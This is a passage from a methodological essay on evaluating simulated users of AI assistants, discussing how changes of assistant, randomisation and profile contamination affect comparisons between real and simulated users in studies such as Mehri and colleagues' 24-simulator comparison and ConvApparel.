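Comparing each person's behaviour with two assistants removes differences in lasting traits such as age and temperament. Many people could be studied this way, as 93% of the 383 people surveyed for *LLMartini* (2025) used at least two models. But they use them for different things. *One Is Not Enough* (2026) describes people combining assistants within a single task to use each one's strengths. Someone who drafts a letter with one assistant and asks another to find faults in the letter will look more critical in the second log, whatever the assistants say. A fairer test would give each person similar tasks with both assistants, in random order so that habits carried over from the first assistant don't always affect the same assistant's results.

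WildChat includes people who changed models by choice. A simple comparison of its GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 users is confounded by date, because GPT-4 made up about 24% of conversations in *WildChat* overall but most of them from January 2024 onwards. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* instead follows 246 users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Both models had the same interface, so a difference in interface cannot explain any change in these users' behaviour after the move.

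For each person, the study measured how much the wording of opening requests varied among the last few GPT-3.5 conversations, and how much it differed between those and the first few GPT-4 conversations. The second figure was significantly higher, which the paper interprets as a return to experimentation. But someone who switched once from one fixed phrasing to another would produce the same result. A new kind of work could also have prompted both the change of model and the new wording. Because WildChat identifies users by network address, some of these "users" may be two people who share a connection. Making the same comparison for people who stayed with GPT-3.5, with their conversations split at an arbitrary date, would show how much wording drifts without a change of model.

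### Before and after a forced change

When a company replaces a model for everyone, users do not choose whether to switch. OpenAI did this in August 2025, when it abruptly replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) tracked Reddit discussions about AI companions around the release. The share of posts reacting to model changes jumped by 0.85 standard deviations, and the share about creative work and sharing fell by 0.69. The timing makes the release a likely cause, but a surge of complaints lowers the share of other topics even if people post about them as much as before. Posts on a forum also don't show how people wrote to GPT-5.

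Users can still leave after a forced change of model. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collects comments from users who grieved for the old model and asked to have it back. If some of them stopped using ChatGPT, the remaining users would look less attached to it, so an analyst should report how many of the earlier users left.

Other parts of the assistant often change on the same day as the model. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to chatbots every day for a month. Mistral moved its chatbot to a new interface on 27 September. On five of eight measures, every daily result after the move fell outside the earlier range, and the answers became more cautious. The visible change was mainly a renamed option, and Mistral did not say which model was behind it. If users had started to object more that week, nobody outside the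 company could have told whether the cause was the model, the layout or the system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions to the model).

An assistant's behaviour may not be stable before a change either. The same study found unusual answers from Claude Opus 5 on five of the nine days it recorded before the release of Opus 5.5. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models behaved very differently in ChatGPT than through OpenAI's API, and that their behaviour through one of the two changed between mid-August and early October. A log that records only the model's name may therefore combine data from several different assistants.

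Because users learn slowly, it is hard to choose how long to observe them. In the first days after a change, people still write prompts the way they learned to with the old model, so a short study can miss how they adapt. Its results can also reflect passing novelty rather than a lasting effect. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, for example, early enthusiasm for warm assistants faded over a month. A longer study gives habits time to settle, but its results can also be affected by holidays, new features and new customers.

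If the company introduces the change gradually, a comparison group helps. Suppose messages get 12% longer among users who receive the new model and 5% longer among those still waiting. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the best estimate of the model's effect is 7 percentage points. This subtraction removes the effects of holidays and news, but not those of a new layout that arrives with the model.

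### Random assignment inside a product

Companies can avoid most of these problems by assigning users to versions at random. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a randomised trial of three versions of a chat model, each of which received at least a million prompts. Users gave "Love" reactions 9.7% more often to a version moderately trained to attract them than to the existing model, and 28% more often to an aggressively trained version. The most visible difference in the replies was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Without random assignment, the aggressive version's users might have looked like unusually cheerful people in the logs.

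Measures of engagement can move in opposite directions. In a three-week trial with about 6,700 users in each group, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) found that a new model raised the share of people who returned within a week by 2.6 percentage points but made sessions 19% shorter. Total active time per user did not change. Someone who saw only session length would have concluded that users had lost interest.

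A randomised trial can also change what the assistant says without changing much of what users do. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) tested a customer service assistant on about 2,700 users. The new version offered to connect people to a human in 2.49% of its replies, down from 9.56%, but the rate at which it handed users over fell only from 8.56% to 8.20%. An analyst who used the offers as a sign of customer frustration would have mistaken the change in the replies for a large drop in frustration.

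Comparisons also depend on whether people or conversations are randomised. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) assigned a version of a coding agent to each conversation, so one person could use several. It found that changing the underlying model affected ratings more than changing the software around it. Randomising by conversation is efficient for comparing ratings of individual conversations, but habits learned with one version can carry over to the next and distort the comparison. To measure how users adapt their prompts or whether they leave, a company needs to keep each person on one version for weeks.

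### Differences worth reporting without a cause

Some questions can be answered without knowing why users behave as they do. A company that wants to test a model for Perplexity should use the short factual requests that Perplexity's users send, whether they already made such requests elsewhere or learned to make them there. A support team can plan weekend staffing if it knows that personal conversations rise on Saturdays, even if it doesn't know why they do.

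Such descriptions do need a representative sample of the traffic. Anthropic can draw one from its own records, but ShareChat covers only conversations that people chose to publish. A careful report would say that "shared Perplexity conversations averaged 1.41 turns between April 2023 and October 2025", without claiming that Perplexity makes people brief. The figure may also become outdated when the product changes, because it may depend partly on the assistant's replies.

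## Comparing real logs with simulations run on another assistant

Researchers often test how well a simulator imitates people by comparing it with stored conversations. The simulated user needs an assistant to talk to, and it is often not the one the real users talked to. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tests 24 simulators in this way.

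### How the comparison of 24 simulators works

Mehri and colleagues started from the English WildChat conversations that Naous and colleagues had cleaned, each with a GPT-4o summary of the user's goal. They sampled 5,000 conversations in which the user wanted working code and 5,000 in which the user wanted a piece of writing. They then gave each goal to 24 user simulators, of which 22 were general-purpose models and two were models trained to imitate people. They told each simulator that users make typos and tend to be lazy, and instructed it to spread information over several turns and stop once it had achieved its goal. The assistant in every simulation was Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

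The comparison then has four steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and describes the user's behaviour without mentioning the topic. The description covers how the user makes requests, responds to the assistant, gives background information and communicates. It also labels what each message does, such as thanking or rejecting, under two standard schemes called DAMSL and SGD.
2. A second model turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings.
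3. A clustering algorithm sorts the real and simulated conversations together into 500 groups of similar behaviour.
4. The researchers compare the share of real conversations in each cluster, P(c), with the share of simulated ones, Q(c).

Their main measure for the last step is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If M(c) is the average of P(c) and Q(c), then

JS = ½ × sum of P(c) × ln[P(c) / M(c)] + ½ × sum of Q(c) × ln[Q(c) / M(c)]

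The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when real and simulated users are spread over the clusters in the same proportions, and about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when they have no cluster in common. For example, with only two clusters, terse users and chatty users, a value of 0.25 could mean that about 84% of real users were terse, compared with 16% of simulated users.

To check the clusters, 15 people looked at sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. They picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

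Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest divergence from real users on coding, at 0.246. For comparison, Mehri and colleagues matched each real conversation with one by a different WildChat user who had a similar goal, and the divergence between these two sets of real conversations was 0.028. The table gives the coding results for three simulators, including UserLM-8b, which Naous and colleagues trained on WildChat.

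| What the description covers | Two groups of real users | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | UserLM-8b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything together | 0.028 | 0.246 | 0.248 | 0.349 |
| Requests | 0.039 | 0.126 | 0.163 | 0.229 |
| Background information | 0.029 | 0.202 | 0.222 | 0.242 |
| Responses to the assistant | 0.032 | 0.279 | 0.302 | 0.408 |
| Communication style | 0.028 | 0.550 | 0.417 | 0.356 |
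| Message labels (DAMSL) | 0.026 | 0.425 | 0.429 | 0.431 |
| Message labels (SGD) | 0.321 | 0.676 | 0.627 | 0.505 |

The SGD row is hard to interpret because even the two groups of real users differ by 0.321. Overall gaps were larger on writing, where the best simulator, UserLM-8b, had a divergence of 0.411, compared with 0.020 between two groups of real users.

### Where the assistant enters

The real users were talking to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the simulated users were talking to a Qwen model about three years newer. The 0.246 is therefore a raw gap, which combines the simulator gap with the assistant effect. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the difference in assistants may have affected their measurements.

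The figure of 0.028 doesn't help to separate the two, because both groups of real users come from WildChat and talked to the same range of assistants. It is also about as low as the method can go, since two random samples of 5,000 conversations from a single population, sorted into 500 clusters, would differ by about 0.025 through chance alone. So the comparison shows that WildChat users with similar goals behave alike when they talk to OpenAI's models, but it doesn't show how the same people would have behaved with Qwen.

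The assistant can also affect the descriptions directly. Most of the instructions for writing them include the assistant's replies, and some cover the exchange rather than the user alone. For example, one covers whether users gave background information unprompted or in answer to the assistant's questions. If one assistant asks more questions, this part of the description will differ even if the users have identical habits.

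Mehri and colleagues also list the terms that best distinguish the coding behaviours Gemini captured, missed or invented. The captured behaviours include rejecting proposed solutions and pointing out errors. Qwen probably makes fewer coding errors than GPT-3.5 did, so real users would have had less to correct. A simulator that corrects Qwen as often as people corrected GPT-3.5 may therefore be correcting it too much, even though the match looks like a success.

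Several of the missed terms, such as "does respond" and "evaluation occurred", look like fragments of statements that the user did not respond or evaluate anything, since the analysis removed common words, probably including "not". If so, the simulator missed, among other things, that many people leave after a single reply. They may have left because of how ChatGPT answered, but the difference could also come from the simulator's tendency to continue conversations, or from the prompt, which told simulated users to spread information over several turns.

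The goal summaries also introduce error. As Mehri and colleagues point out, a summary can leave out context that the original user had, and the simulator can't reproduce that context. Running the simulators with the original assistants would remove the assistant effect but wouldn't restore the missing context.

### How large the assistant effect would have to be

Divergences can't be added and subtracted like the averages in the earlier decomposition. But the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence behaves like a distance, so the direct route between two groups is never longer than a detour through a third. Let R(A) be real users with OpenAI's models, R(B) real users with Qwen, and S(B) simulated users with Qwen. Then

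√JS[R(A), S(B)] ≤ √JS[R(A), R(B)] + √JS[R(B), S(B)]

The left side is √0.246, or 0.496, for the best coding simulator. The first term on the right is the unknown assistant effect and the second is the unknown simulator gap. Each assumed value of the assistant effect therefore sets limits on the simulator gap:

| Assumed divergence between real users of the two assistants | Smallest possible simulator gap | Largest possible simulator gap |
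| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.246 |
| 0.010 | 0.157 | 0.355 |
| 0.050 | 0.074 | 0.518 |
| 0.108 | 0.028 | 0.680 |

These are mathematical limits that ignore sampling noise, and the true value is unlikely to be right at either end. Still, the range widens quickly as the assistant effect grows, and an effect of 0.05, a fifth of the raw gap, would allow a simulator gap anywhere from 0.074 to 0.518.

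The assistant effect would have to be at least 0.108 for Gemini to be as close to real users as they are to each other (0.028). With only two clusters, an effect of that size could mean that changing the assistant raised the share of users showing a behaviour from about 27% to 73%. None of the earlier experiments with real people found a change that large in a single behaviour.

However, the divergence covers many behaviours at once, so small changes add up. If a new assistant raised each of ten unrelated behaviours from 44% of users to 56%, the divergence over all ten would be about 0.07. With 17 such behaviours, it would be about 0.11. Sorting the conversations into 500 clusters would hide some of these changes and lower the divergence. The assistant seems unlikely to account for the whole gap, but it could account for enough to make 0.246 a poor estimate of how far the best simulator is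 from real users.

### Why rankings are safer than gaps

All 24 simulators talked to the same Qwen model, so differences between them can't come from using different assistants. It is less certain which simulators behave more like real users, because the real users were talking to ChatGPT.

Suppose real users thank ChatGPT in 2% of their messages and would thank Qwen in 5%. If two simulators thank Qwen in 20% and 30% of their messages, the first is closer to both user rates, so comparing them with ChatGPT logs still ranks them correctly. But if the simulators' rates were 2% and 5%, the comparison would favour the first, even though the second matches how often real users would thank Qwen. A ranking is fairly safe when all the simulators err in the same direction by much more than the assistant effect.

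Many of the differences in the study are probably large enough to survive a change of assistant. The coding divergences ranged from 0.246 to 0.608, for example, and the worst simulator would be unlikely to move to the top. The order of the leaders means much less, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.246, humanlm-opinion (the other trained simulator) 0.247 and GPT-5.4 0.248, and a slight change in the target could reorder them. The ranking also depends on the behaviour being measured, since Gemini is best overall on coding but well behind UserLM-8b on communication style.

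The ranking could also change if some simulators react to Qwen differently from how they would react to ChatGPT. Seven of the simulators were Qwen3.5 models, including the one that played the assistant. These might accept replies in a familiar style more readily than the other simulators do, though the study gives no evidence either way.

Mehri and colleagues tested whether the ranking depended on their method. With different embedding models, the rank correlations for the Jensen-Shannon divergence were 0.87 to 0.97, and with different clustering algorithms or numbers of clusters they were at least 0.97. None of the checks in the main paper or appendices used a different assistant.

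When Mehri and colleagues embedded the raw conversations instead of the behaviour descriptions, the coding divergences fell to between 0.039 and 0.170, even though the real and simulated conversations contained replies from different assistants. They concluded that these embeddings mainly captured similarities in wording and meaning, which hid the differences in behaviour. The lower divergences therefore can't show that the choice of assistant has little effect on how users behave.

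### How far reply style can move a simulated user

In the booking tests mentioned earlier, Teja and colleagues did vary the assistant, but only its style of reply. Each of the 500 tasks took between 11 and 38 steps, with instructions of about 929 words. A script determined in advance which bookings would succeed, so the wording of a reply couldn't affect whether a hotel room was available. The assistant got booking details wrong less than 0.4% of the time, so nearly all the failures came from the simulator.

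The table shows the share of tasks that one simulator, running on Qwen3 235B, carried out exactly as instructed. The second prompt told the simulator to keep a written record of what it had tried, what had happened and what to do next.

| Assistant's reply | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with a written record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names the task and says whether it succeeded | 62.8% | 96.0% |
| Says only whether the attempt succeeded | 72.6% | 93.2% |
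| Repeats the details of the attempt | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| Lists everything tried so far | 82.0% | 90.6% |
| Repeats the details and suggests alternatives after a failure | 90.0% | 93.4% |
| Standard deviation across the five styles (points) | 12.4 | 2.0 |

As in the earlier taxi example, the details the assistant repeats serve as the simulator's memory. Of the tasks that failed when the assistant only named the task and the result, 82.8% succeeded when it repeated the details. However, listing all previous attempts produced a lower score than repeating only the latest one, and Teja and colleagues don't explain why.

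The written record gives the simulator the same help whatever the style of reply, which is why the spread falls from 12.4 points to 2.0. With a version of the record that listed the options tried and remaining but not whether the last attempt had worked, the simulator scored only 35.0%, because in about half the tasks it booked a taxi and then kept asking for the other models. The full record lowered the score of a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, from 25.2% to 16.8%, so this remedy needs a fairly capable simulator.

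The 30-point range overstates the effect on each message, because one wrong step fails the whole task. If a task had 20 equally difficult and independent steps, success rates of 62.8% and 92.8% would correspond to getting 97.7% and 99.6% of the steps right.

These results also show how the ranking of simulators could depend on the assistant. A hypothetical simulator that succeeded in 80% of tasks whatever the reply style would beat the ordinary prompt with the first two kinds of reply in the table and lose to it with the other three. A researcher who tested both with only one assistant would have no way of knowing that the ranking could change.

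A realistic simulator should be as sensitive to the assistant as people are, so one that reacts less isn't necessarily more realistic. Teja and colleagues wanted simulators that follow instructions, so they treated any influence of reply style as a fault. But people forget what they have tried, and a reply that repeats the details may help them too. The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show how sensitive people are.

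### Other comparisons of real and simulated users

The mismatch also affects later work by some of the same researchers. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to read a conversation and write a profile of the user's task and habits. A simulator then follows the profile in a new conversation, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how closely the simulated user resembles the original user. The original conversations come from seven collections, five with real users and two with simulated users. The real users talked to assistants ranging from early chatbots to coding agents. In the tests, GPT-5.4 mini played the user, the assistant and the judge.

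Profiles from a small untrained model scored 3.41 out of 10, those from GPT-5.5 scored 3.90, and those from the small model after training scored 4.95. All these simulations used the same assistant, so the improvement is fairly credible. The score of 4.95 itself is harder to interpret, because even a perfect simulator might not score 10 when it is responding to different replies from those the original user received.

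Mehri and colleagues anticipated this and told the judge to allow for differences in the assistant's replies. *SimulatorArena* (2025) simply instructs its judge to compare only the users' style and not the assistants'. With either instruction, the judge still has no evidence of how the original user would have responded to the other assistant's replies. If GPT-5.4 mini answers a question fully and the simulated user asks nothing further, the judge has to guess whether the original user would have done the same. The judges that guided the training in the profile study saw only the users' messages, so they couldn't take the replies into account.

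Naous and colleagues' work is less affected by this problem. To test how well their simulator predicts people's wording and when they leave, they gave it the real conversation up to that point, so no replacement assistant was involved. They did use GPT-4o as a replacement in their coding and mathematics tests, but there they compared two simulators with each other, not with people. GPT-4o's lower success rate with the trained simulator therefore shows that the choice of simulator affects the result, but not which simulator's result is closer to what real users would experience.

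*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided the mismatch by having 530 people and simulated versions of them talk to the same four models.

| Study | Assistant with real users | Assistant with simulated users | Claims that survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mehri and colleagues, 24 simulators | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Qwen3.5-122B | Large differences between simulators |
| Liu and colleagues | Many models in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M | GPT-4o-mini | Large differences between simulators, and probably the largest gaps in feedback |
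| Mehri and colleagues, user profiles | Many, across the five collections with real users | GPT-5.4 mini | Improvement from better profiles, but not the absolute scores |
| Naous and colleagues, wording and leaving | The models in the original logs | None, as the simulator continues real conversations | Comparisons with real users |
| Naous and colleagues, coding and mathematics | No real users | GPT-4o | Differences between simulators |
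| Kirk and colleagues, PRISM-X | Four Llama-based models | The same four | Comparisons with real users of those models |

### Gaps that the assistant probably can't explain

Some differences between real and simulated users are probably too large for the change of assistant to explain. Mehri and colleagues found that terms such as "thanks awesome", "friendliness" and "formal pleasantries" were typical of the behaviour Gemini invented, while the behaviour it missed was terse and businesslike. The change of assistant could explain this only if real users were far warmer towards Qwen than towards ChatGPT. In the shared ChatGPT conversations described earlier, politeness changed only modestly between 2023 and 2025, although both the models and the users had changed.

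The results of Liu and colleagues provide a more direct argument. They labelled the feedback in each user message, such as praise, complaints or requests to try again, and calculated what share of the labels would have to change for simulated users to match real ones. The share was about 45% for simulated users running on GPT-4o-mini and 6.7% for UserLM, which talked to the same assistant. UserLM had learned from real people's messages, so its behaviour is a rough guide to how people would have responded to GPT-4o-mini. If that assistant had drastically changed people's feedback, UserLM's feedback should have changed too.

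This argument is weaker if UserLM repeated habits it learned from ChatGPT's users without reacting much to the new assistant, or if some of the test conversations were in its training data. Even so, it is more likely that the 45% gap comes mainly from simulators that praise too much than that real users would have praised GPT-4o-mini heavily.

Kirk and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Simulated users talked to the same models as real people did, but they still chose different topics and were much more like one another than real people were. The models' replies can't have influenced the choice of opening topic, because users make that choice before the first reply.

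Other gaps deserve more caution. If Qwen often ends its replies by offering further help, a simulated user may write "yes, thanks" where a WildChat user had nothing to answer. The average conversation lengths in Liu and colleagues' study are also doubtful, because they partly reflect rules that made the simulators continue until the fourth turn and stop after the tenth.

### Tests that would separate the two

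The easiest test is for Mehri and colleagues to rerun their comparison on only the opening messages in their existing data, since no reply in the conversation can have influenced those. If simulated users are already too polite or too wordy in their first message, the assistant's replies aren't needed to explain it. The goal summaries and the instruction to hold information back could still contribute.

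They could also compare real users of GPT-3.5 with real users of GPT-4 in WildChat, matched by goal. A divergence close to the 0.028 between two groups of real users would suggest that at least this change of assistant hardly matters. A large divergence would be ambiguous, because the two groups also differ in when they used the service and who they were.

Mehri and colleagues could check the rankings by rerunning a few simulators with a second assistant. Generating the conversations for one simulator and one task took them about three hours on eight high-end graphics processors, so this is feasible. If one of the original OpenAI models is still available, using it as the second assistant would also let them measure the simulator gap with that model.

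Measuring the simulator gap with Qwen requires real conversations with Qwen. A few hundred might be enough, but not with 500 clusters. With 500 real and 500 simulated conversations, chance alone would then produce a divergence of more than 0.25, as large as the best simulator's gap. With 50 clusters, this divergence would be about 0.025. Mehri and colleagues found that their rankings were almost unchanged when they used 50 clusters instead of 500.

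## Simulators and user profiles learned from one assistant's logs

Researchers often build simulated users from logs, so the assistant in those logs can influence later tests of other assistants. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a user building a voice application who asked for accurate speech models that could run without a graphics card. The coding agent chose faster-whisper and Kokoro-82M. A language model then summarised the session as a profile for a simulator and listed both models as requirements. If a new agent picked equally good alternatives, the simulated user could object, although the real user never asked for faster-whisper or Kokoro-82M.

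Moods can enter a profile in the same way. Suppose that all of an assistant's users are identical, and that they complain after every faulty reply and at no other time. Each user gets four replies, and each reply has a 50% chance of being faulty. By chance, 31% of these users will complain three or four times, and their profiles may describe them as demanding. If a new assistant makes faulty replies only 10% of the time, fewer than 1% of users will complain that often, but a simulator that follows the old profiles will still play a demanding user 31% of the time.

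### Labels taken from a whole conversation

*Controllable User Simulation* shows mathematically how this happens. In the usual method, a language model reads each finished conversation and gives it a label z, such as "ended up frustrated". The simulator then learns to write each user message from the label and the history. Let A be the assistant in the logs, and let R(u | h) be the probability that real users write message u after history h. By Bayes' rule, the trained simulator writes u with probability

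S(u | h, z) = R(u | h) × P_A(z | h, u) / P_A(z | h)

The fraction measures how much more likely the label becomes once the user has written u, if A writes all the remaining replies. The simulator's choice of message therefore depends on what A would have done next, even when B has replaced A. If the label is a trait fixed before the conversation, the fraction is the same for every assistant.

The paper's example is a shop assistant that answers a vague request by recommending one of two products. Customers buy the good product 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the poor one 20% of the time. The assistant in the logs recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. A simulator trained with the label "buys" or "leaves" draws "buys" half the time, before the conversation starts, and acts accordingly. A new assistant that always recommended the good product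 would sell to 80% of real customers but only 50% of simulated ones. One that always recommended the poor product would also sell to 50% of simulated customers, so the best and worst assistants would get the same score in the test.

A tester might want to simulate only the users who end up satisfied, but this group also changes with the assistant. Suppose half of all requests are easy and half are hard. The old assistant satisfies everyone with an easy request and half of those with a hard one, so a third of its satisfied users made hard requests. A stricter assistant satisfies half of the users with easy requests and a tenth of those with hard ones, so only a sixth of its satisfied users made hard requests. A simulator of satisfied users learned from the old assistant's logs would still open with a hard request a third of the time, twice as often as it should when testing the stricter assistant.

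Weighting the simulated conversations can correct this, but the weights multiply from message to message, as they do with reweighted logs, so their variance grows with conversation length. If every message added as much variance as the opening one does here, a thousand conversations with ten user messages each would be about as informative as 308 equally weighted ones. *Controllable User Simulation* calls this growth "controllability collapse" and treats it as unavoidable when the assistant changes. That seems too strong. If the new assistant had halved the success rate for both kinds of request, the mix of requests among satisfied users would have stayed the same and the conversations would need no weights.

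### Keeping later replies out of the simulator

Besides using only traits fixed beforehand, *Controllable User Simulation* proposes two changes to training. First, the simulator describes the user's current mood, mental effort and intention before each message, using only the history so far. Frustration can then arise from a bad reply rather than from a label assigned at the end of the conversation. Second, the training data includes the assistant's system prompt, so the simulator can learn how users behave with different kinds of assistant. During the test, the simulator receives the new assistant's prompt.

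The researchers trained simulators on real shoppers' conversations with nine assistants and ran them with four others. The table shows the results for the terse "matchmaker" mentioned earlier.

| Measure | Real shoppers | Simulator with whole-conversation labels | Simulator with a state updated each turn | Updated state plus the assistant's prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words per message | 11.7 | 25.4 | 14.1 | 11.8 |
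| Negative sentiment | 11.9% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 12.2% |
| Step-by-step refinement of requests | 41.3% | 8.8% | 24.8% | 40.9% |

With both changes, the simulator very closely matched real shoppers who had used an assistant that was not in the simulator's training data. The comparison is slightly mismatched because the simulated shoppers talked to a model trained to imitate the original assistants.

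The results on WildChat are weaker. Real conversations averaged 4.31 turns, compared with 7.37 for a simulator trained with a summary of the whole conversation and 4.78 for one with a state updated each turn. Real users refined their requests step by step 48.4% of the time, while the two simulators did so 28.7% and 30.2% of the time, respectively. Updating the state corrected most of the error in conversation length but made little difference to how often the simulator refined its requests.

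A simulator that predicts its own state is also hard to steer towards a particular kind of user. The paper therefore adds a version in which the tester sets a starting mood and a rule for how the mood changes in response to the assistant. With a "low patience" rule, for example, repeated misunderstandings quickly make the user frustrated. The next table shows how often frustration appeared with each of the four new assistants.

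| Assistant | Real shoppers | Simulator labelled "ends frustrated" | Average reactivity rule | Low patience rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wordy expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% | 38.6% |
| Empathetic listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Terse matchmaker | 11.9% | 75.6% | 16.6% | 32.4% |
| Enthusiastic rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 14.6% |

High rates are expected from the simulator labelled "ends frustrated", since the label asks for frustrated users. Its flaw is that the rate hardly changes between assistants, so testers can't see which ones are good at calming people down. They can see such differences with the low patience rule, but the study did not measure impatient shoppers separately, so it can't show whether 38.6% is realistic.

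### Dissatisfaction written into a profile

Zhou and colleagues, from UCLA and the evaluation company Arena, tested whether existing checks can detect contaminated profiles. They started with real sessions in which people worked with an agent to make things such as web apps, games and documents. They replayed each session with a new agent and a simulator that had a profile of the original user. To test a fault, they ran the same session with the same agent, with and without the fault.

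One of the ten faults deliberately added to the simulator turned the user's dissatisfaction with the original agent into a lasting trait. The simulated user then distrusted the new agent and kept asking for corrections even when the work met the requirements. By one count, it asked for about seven more corrections per session than the unaltered simulator.

The table shows which faults each of the three existing evaluation suites detected. A suite detected a fault if at least one of its measures gave the faulty replays reliably lower scores.

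| Fault in the simulated user | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays dissatisfied because of the old agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Favours one agent | No | No | No |
| Approves broken work | Yes | No | No |
| Stops too early | No | No | Yes |
| States every requirement at the start | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pursues a different goal | No | Yes | No |
| Forgets requirements | No | No | Yes |
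| Writes in a different style | Yes | No | Yes |
| Switches language | Yes | Yes | No |
| Helps the agent to debug | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Zhou and colleagues' suite detected all ten, though they designed it in response to the gaps in the others. Among other things, it checks whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as real users. Contaminated profiles lowered this agreement by 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.11). The average loss is small, but Zhou and colleagues report that the scores and ranks of the affected agents could change substantially.

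All three existing suites detected the contaminated profiles, but the researchers could compare them with replays of the same sessions without the fault. Someone with only one set of profiles can't make that comparison. Partial contamination is also much harder to spot. When only 10% of the replays in a set had the fault, the best measure scored the clean set higher 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human raters who compared pairs of replays identified the contaminated one with 51% accuracy.

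Even the replays without a deliberate fault may have been contaminated, because their profiles also came from whole sessions. One of those profiles was the one that listed the two speech models.

### Profiles and simulators from WildChat

*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan et al., 2026) extracted 7,275 profiles from WildChat users' conversations with GPT-4o. For each user, GPT-4o wrote up to 15 commands for a simulator, with examples quoted from the user's messages. Most of the published commands concern style, such as repeating words for emphasis, but one tells the simulator to "request additional examples or options when unsatisfied".

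A conditional command like this is safer than a trait such as "demanding", because it applies only if the simulated user has a reason to be unsatisfied. But the profile can only contain reactions to things GPT-4o did. If GPT-4o never refused this person's requests or asked for clarification, the simulated reaction to either is a guess.

Zhu and colleagues used simulated users to repeat 600 of the conversations, with and without profiles, and used a language model to judge whether the simulated users matched the original ones on five aspects of behaviour. The profiles raised the average match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time with or without profiles, while the average for the other four aspects rose from 7% to 33%.

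This is a clear improvement, but the test was partly circular. The profile came entirely from other conversations in only 70 of the 600 cases. In the other 530, Zhu and colleagues removed the examples quoted from the test conversation but kept the commands, which that conversation had helped to shape. The simulated users also talked to GPT-4o, as the real ones had, so the test gives no evidence about a different assistant.

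Zhu and colleagues then gave the profiles to simulated customers of an airline and a shop, served by an agent running on GPT-4.1. The agent's average success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for the airline and 3.5 points lower for the shop than with simulated customers who had no profiles. The change ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3, depending on which model played the customer. Zhu and colleagues call this a realistic stress test, but they had no real customers to compare with. The profiles came from conversations with GPT-4o, and people may behave quite differently when changing a flight than when asking GPT-4o for more captions.

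UserLM-8b, which Naous and colleagues trained on WildChat, is given GPT-4o's summary of what the user wanted, not a written profile of the user's habits. Keeping these summaries general limits how much they reveal about later turns, but they may still reveal something because GPT-4o wrote them from the whole conversation. For example, if a suggestion from ChatGPT made someone change their plans, the summary might include the new plan, and the simulator would then have it from the first turn.

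There is some evidence that UserLM-8b works beyond WildChat. Naous and colleagues tested how well it predicted users' messages in PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. UserLM-8b's perplexity was 4.33 on WildChat and 7.42 on PRISM, where the best model they had not trained had a perplexity of 20.80. The increase from WildChat to PRISM doesn't show how much a change of assistant matters, because the people and topics also differ between the two collections.

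Naous and colleagues also tested simulators with an assistant that said it didn't know the answer and suggested another topic. UserLM-8b kept to its original question about 95% of the time, compared with 71% for a prompted GPT-4o. The researchers count this as an advantage, but they give no figure for real people, some of whom would presumably accept the suggestion or leave. UserLM-8b may therefore be more realistic here, or it may keep to its question more often than real people would.

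### A helpful and an unhelpful shopping assistant

A more direct test is to build a simulator from one assistant's conversations, run it with another assistant, and compare its behaviour with that of the second assistant's real users. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, call this counterfactual validation. They collected the data at Google by paying 897 people to shop for clothing and footwear by chat. Each person had four tasks, which produced 4,146 conversations in total.

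The researchers randomly sent 80% of tasks to a helpful assistant and 20% to an unhelpful one. The unhelpful assistant subtly misread requests, asked about side issues and added irrelevant fun facts, and its product search was deliberately poor. In a summary also titled *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) write that participants did not know there were two assistants but did know that the system was a prototype and might perform badly. Because the researchers randomised tasks rather than people, one person could use both assistants, and a bad experience could affect the next task.

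After each conversation, participants reviewed it and recorded how they had felt at each turn. On a scale from 0 to 1, average satisfaction was 0.38 with the helpful assistant and 0.23 with the unhelpful one. Frustration rose from 0.06 to 0.16 and confusion from 0.06 to 0.10. Participants' behaviour seems to have changed less than their feelings. Acceptance of recommendations fell by 10.8%, which was not statistically significant, and conversations with the unhelpful assistant ended only slightly earlier.

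These ratings also show that a log reveals little about a user's mood. A language model's estimates of frustration correlated only weakly with what participants reported (0.168). Estimates by people who read the transcripts did no better (0.12), but they correlated much more strongly with the model's estimates (0.485). The model also exaggerated the difference between the two assistants, perhaps because some of the replies were visibly bad. A profile that describes someone as frustrated may therefore reflect how the conversation looks to an outsider more than how the person felt.

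Meshi and colleagues tested three simulators based on Google's Gemini models:

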